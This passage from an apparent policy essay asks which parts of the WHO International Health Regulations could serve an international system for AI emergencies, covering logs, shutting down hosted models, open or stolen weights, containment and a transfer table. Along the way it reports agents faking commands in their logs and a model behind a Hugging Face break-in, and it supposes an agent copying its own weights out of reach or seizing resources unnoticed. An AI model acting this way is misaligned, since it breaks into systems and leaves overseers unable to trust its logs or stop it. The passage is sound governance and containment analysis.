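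An AI alert system could also borrow from Article 11 of the IHR, under which WHO sends states information in confidence before the public hears it. National contact points would get the technical traces, while the public would learn only which systems to disconnect and where to get help. With nearly 200 governments receiving them, though, the traces would probably leak within days. Officials would also need telephones or radio links that did not depend on the affected networks if an intruder might be reading their e-mail, a risk that health agencies rarely face in a disease outbreak.

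### What is easier in AI

Computers keep records that bodies do not. Hugging Face used them to reconstruct what its intruder did, whereas investigators in Congo had to interview coffin makers to find out when the Ebola outbreak had begun. The records are imperfect. Some of OpenAI's agents faked the commands in their logs, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies cannot always monitor the material users give a model and that logging users' data raises privacy problems. Even so, investigators can usually learn more from a flawed log than from a relative's memory of a funeral seven months earlier.

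AI also has few leading developers. An outbreak can start in any village, so WHO has to watch everywhere. An AI co-ordinator could reach the developers of nearly all the most capable models with perhaps a dozen phone calls. These calls would miss the thousands of companies that build products on those models, but they would often be enough to find the source of an emergency.

The greatest advantage over a disease outbreak is that a developer can switch off a hosted model, one that runs only on computers the developer controls or rents, whereas nobody can recall a virus. When xAI restricted Grok country by country, it showed that a company can change a hosted system precisely, but also that it can choose to do less than it could. OpenAI deactivated the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody has had to search for remaining copies the way health workers search for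 remaining cases.

Switching a model off does not undo what it has already done, however, and may hurt hospitals that depend on it.

### When nobody can switch a model off

This advantage disappears once other people have a model's weights. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies or see their logs. Somani and colleagues list models with published weights among the obstacles to early detection, because people can use and modify them with little oversight. Stolen weights create the same difficulty, and the thief will also try to hide. An agent that copied its own weights to outside computers would be harder still to stop, because there would be no human operator whom authorities could order to shut it down.

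The health comparison fits better once the threat is spreading, because the response then depends on warning potential victims and limiting the spread. Somani and colleagues say that firewalls and malware detection would be essential but might not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The most capable models need expensive hardware, so cloud companies could search for suspicious use, but smaller models can run where nobody monitors them.

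Gruetzemacher's last resort is to cut the networks, data centres or electricity on which an uncontrolled system depends. He accepts that this could itself be catastrophic, for example by shutting off life-support machines, so governments would probably hesitate until very late. Protecting weights from theft, as Somani and colleagues recommend, is far less disruptive. Once weights are published, the developer can no longer prevent misuse, so a government that wanted a say in the release would need it before publication.

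### Which parts of the IHR transfer

| Part of the IHR | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| National IHR Focal Points | Transfers | Every government needs a desk that answers at any hour, whatever the hazard |
| Confidential consultation with WHO | Transfers | An unsure government can ask for advice without making a formal report |
| Use of unofficial reports | Transfers | Victims and journalists often notice an incident before the responsible state does |
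| Annex 2 decision instrument | Transfers with changes | It must cover harm other than disease, and thefts of weights or losses of control before anyone is hurt |
| Notification within 24 hours | Transfers with changes | The developer must first tell its government, and the time should run from the developer's discovery |
| Verification | Transfers with changes | The source may be unknown, so the request must go to every state that hosts a leading developer |
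| Declaration by one official | Transfers with changes | A single decision-maker is fast, but 48 hours of consultation is too long |
| Emergency Committee | Transfers with changes | Members must be on call, and those with a stake in the company or its rivals must not vote |
| Temporary recommendations | Transfers with changes | They should last days instead of three months and can ask a developer to switch a model off |
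| Standing recommendations | Transfers with changes | They suit gradual harm, once companies count it in the same way |
| Confidential sharing among states | Transfers with changes | Technical details could help attackers, so they need secure channels and early repairs |
| Core capacities | Transfers with changes | Every country can build cyber defences, but few can examine an advanced model themselves |
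| International expert teams | Transfers with changes | The developer's home state must be able to admit them to company premises and records |
| Laboratory confirmation of a case | Does not transfer | No test establishes that an AI system is dangerous |
| Reciprocity among nearly all states | Does not transfer | Most leading developers are in two countries, so others have little to report in return |
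| Amendments that bind states unless they opt out | Does not transfer | No AI organisation has this power, and a treaty would have to create it |
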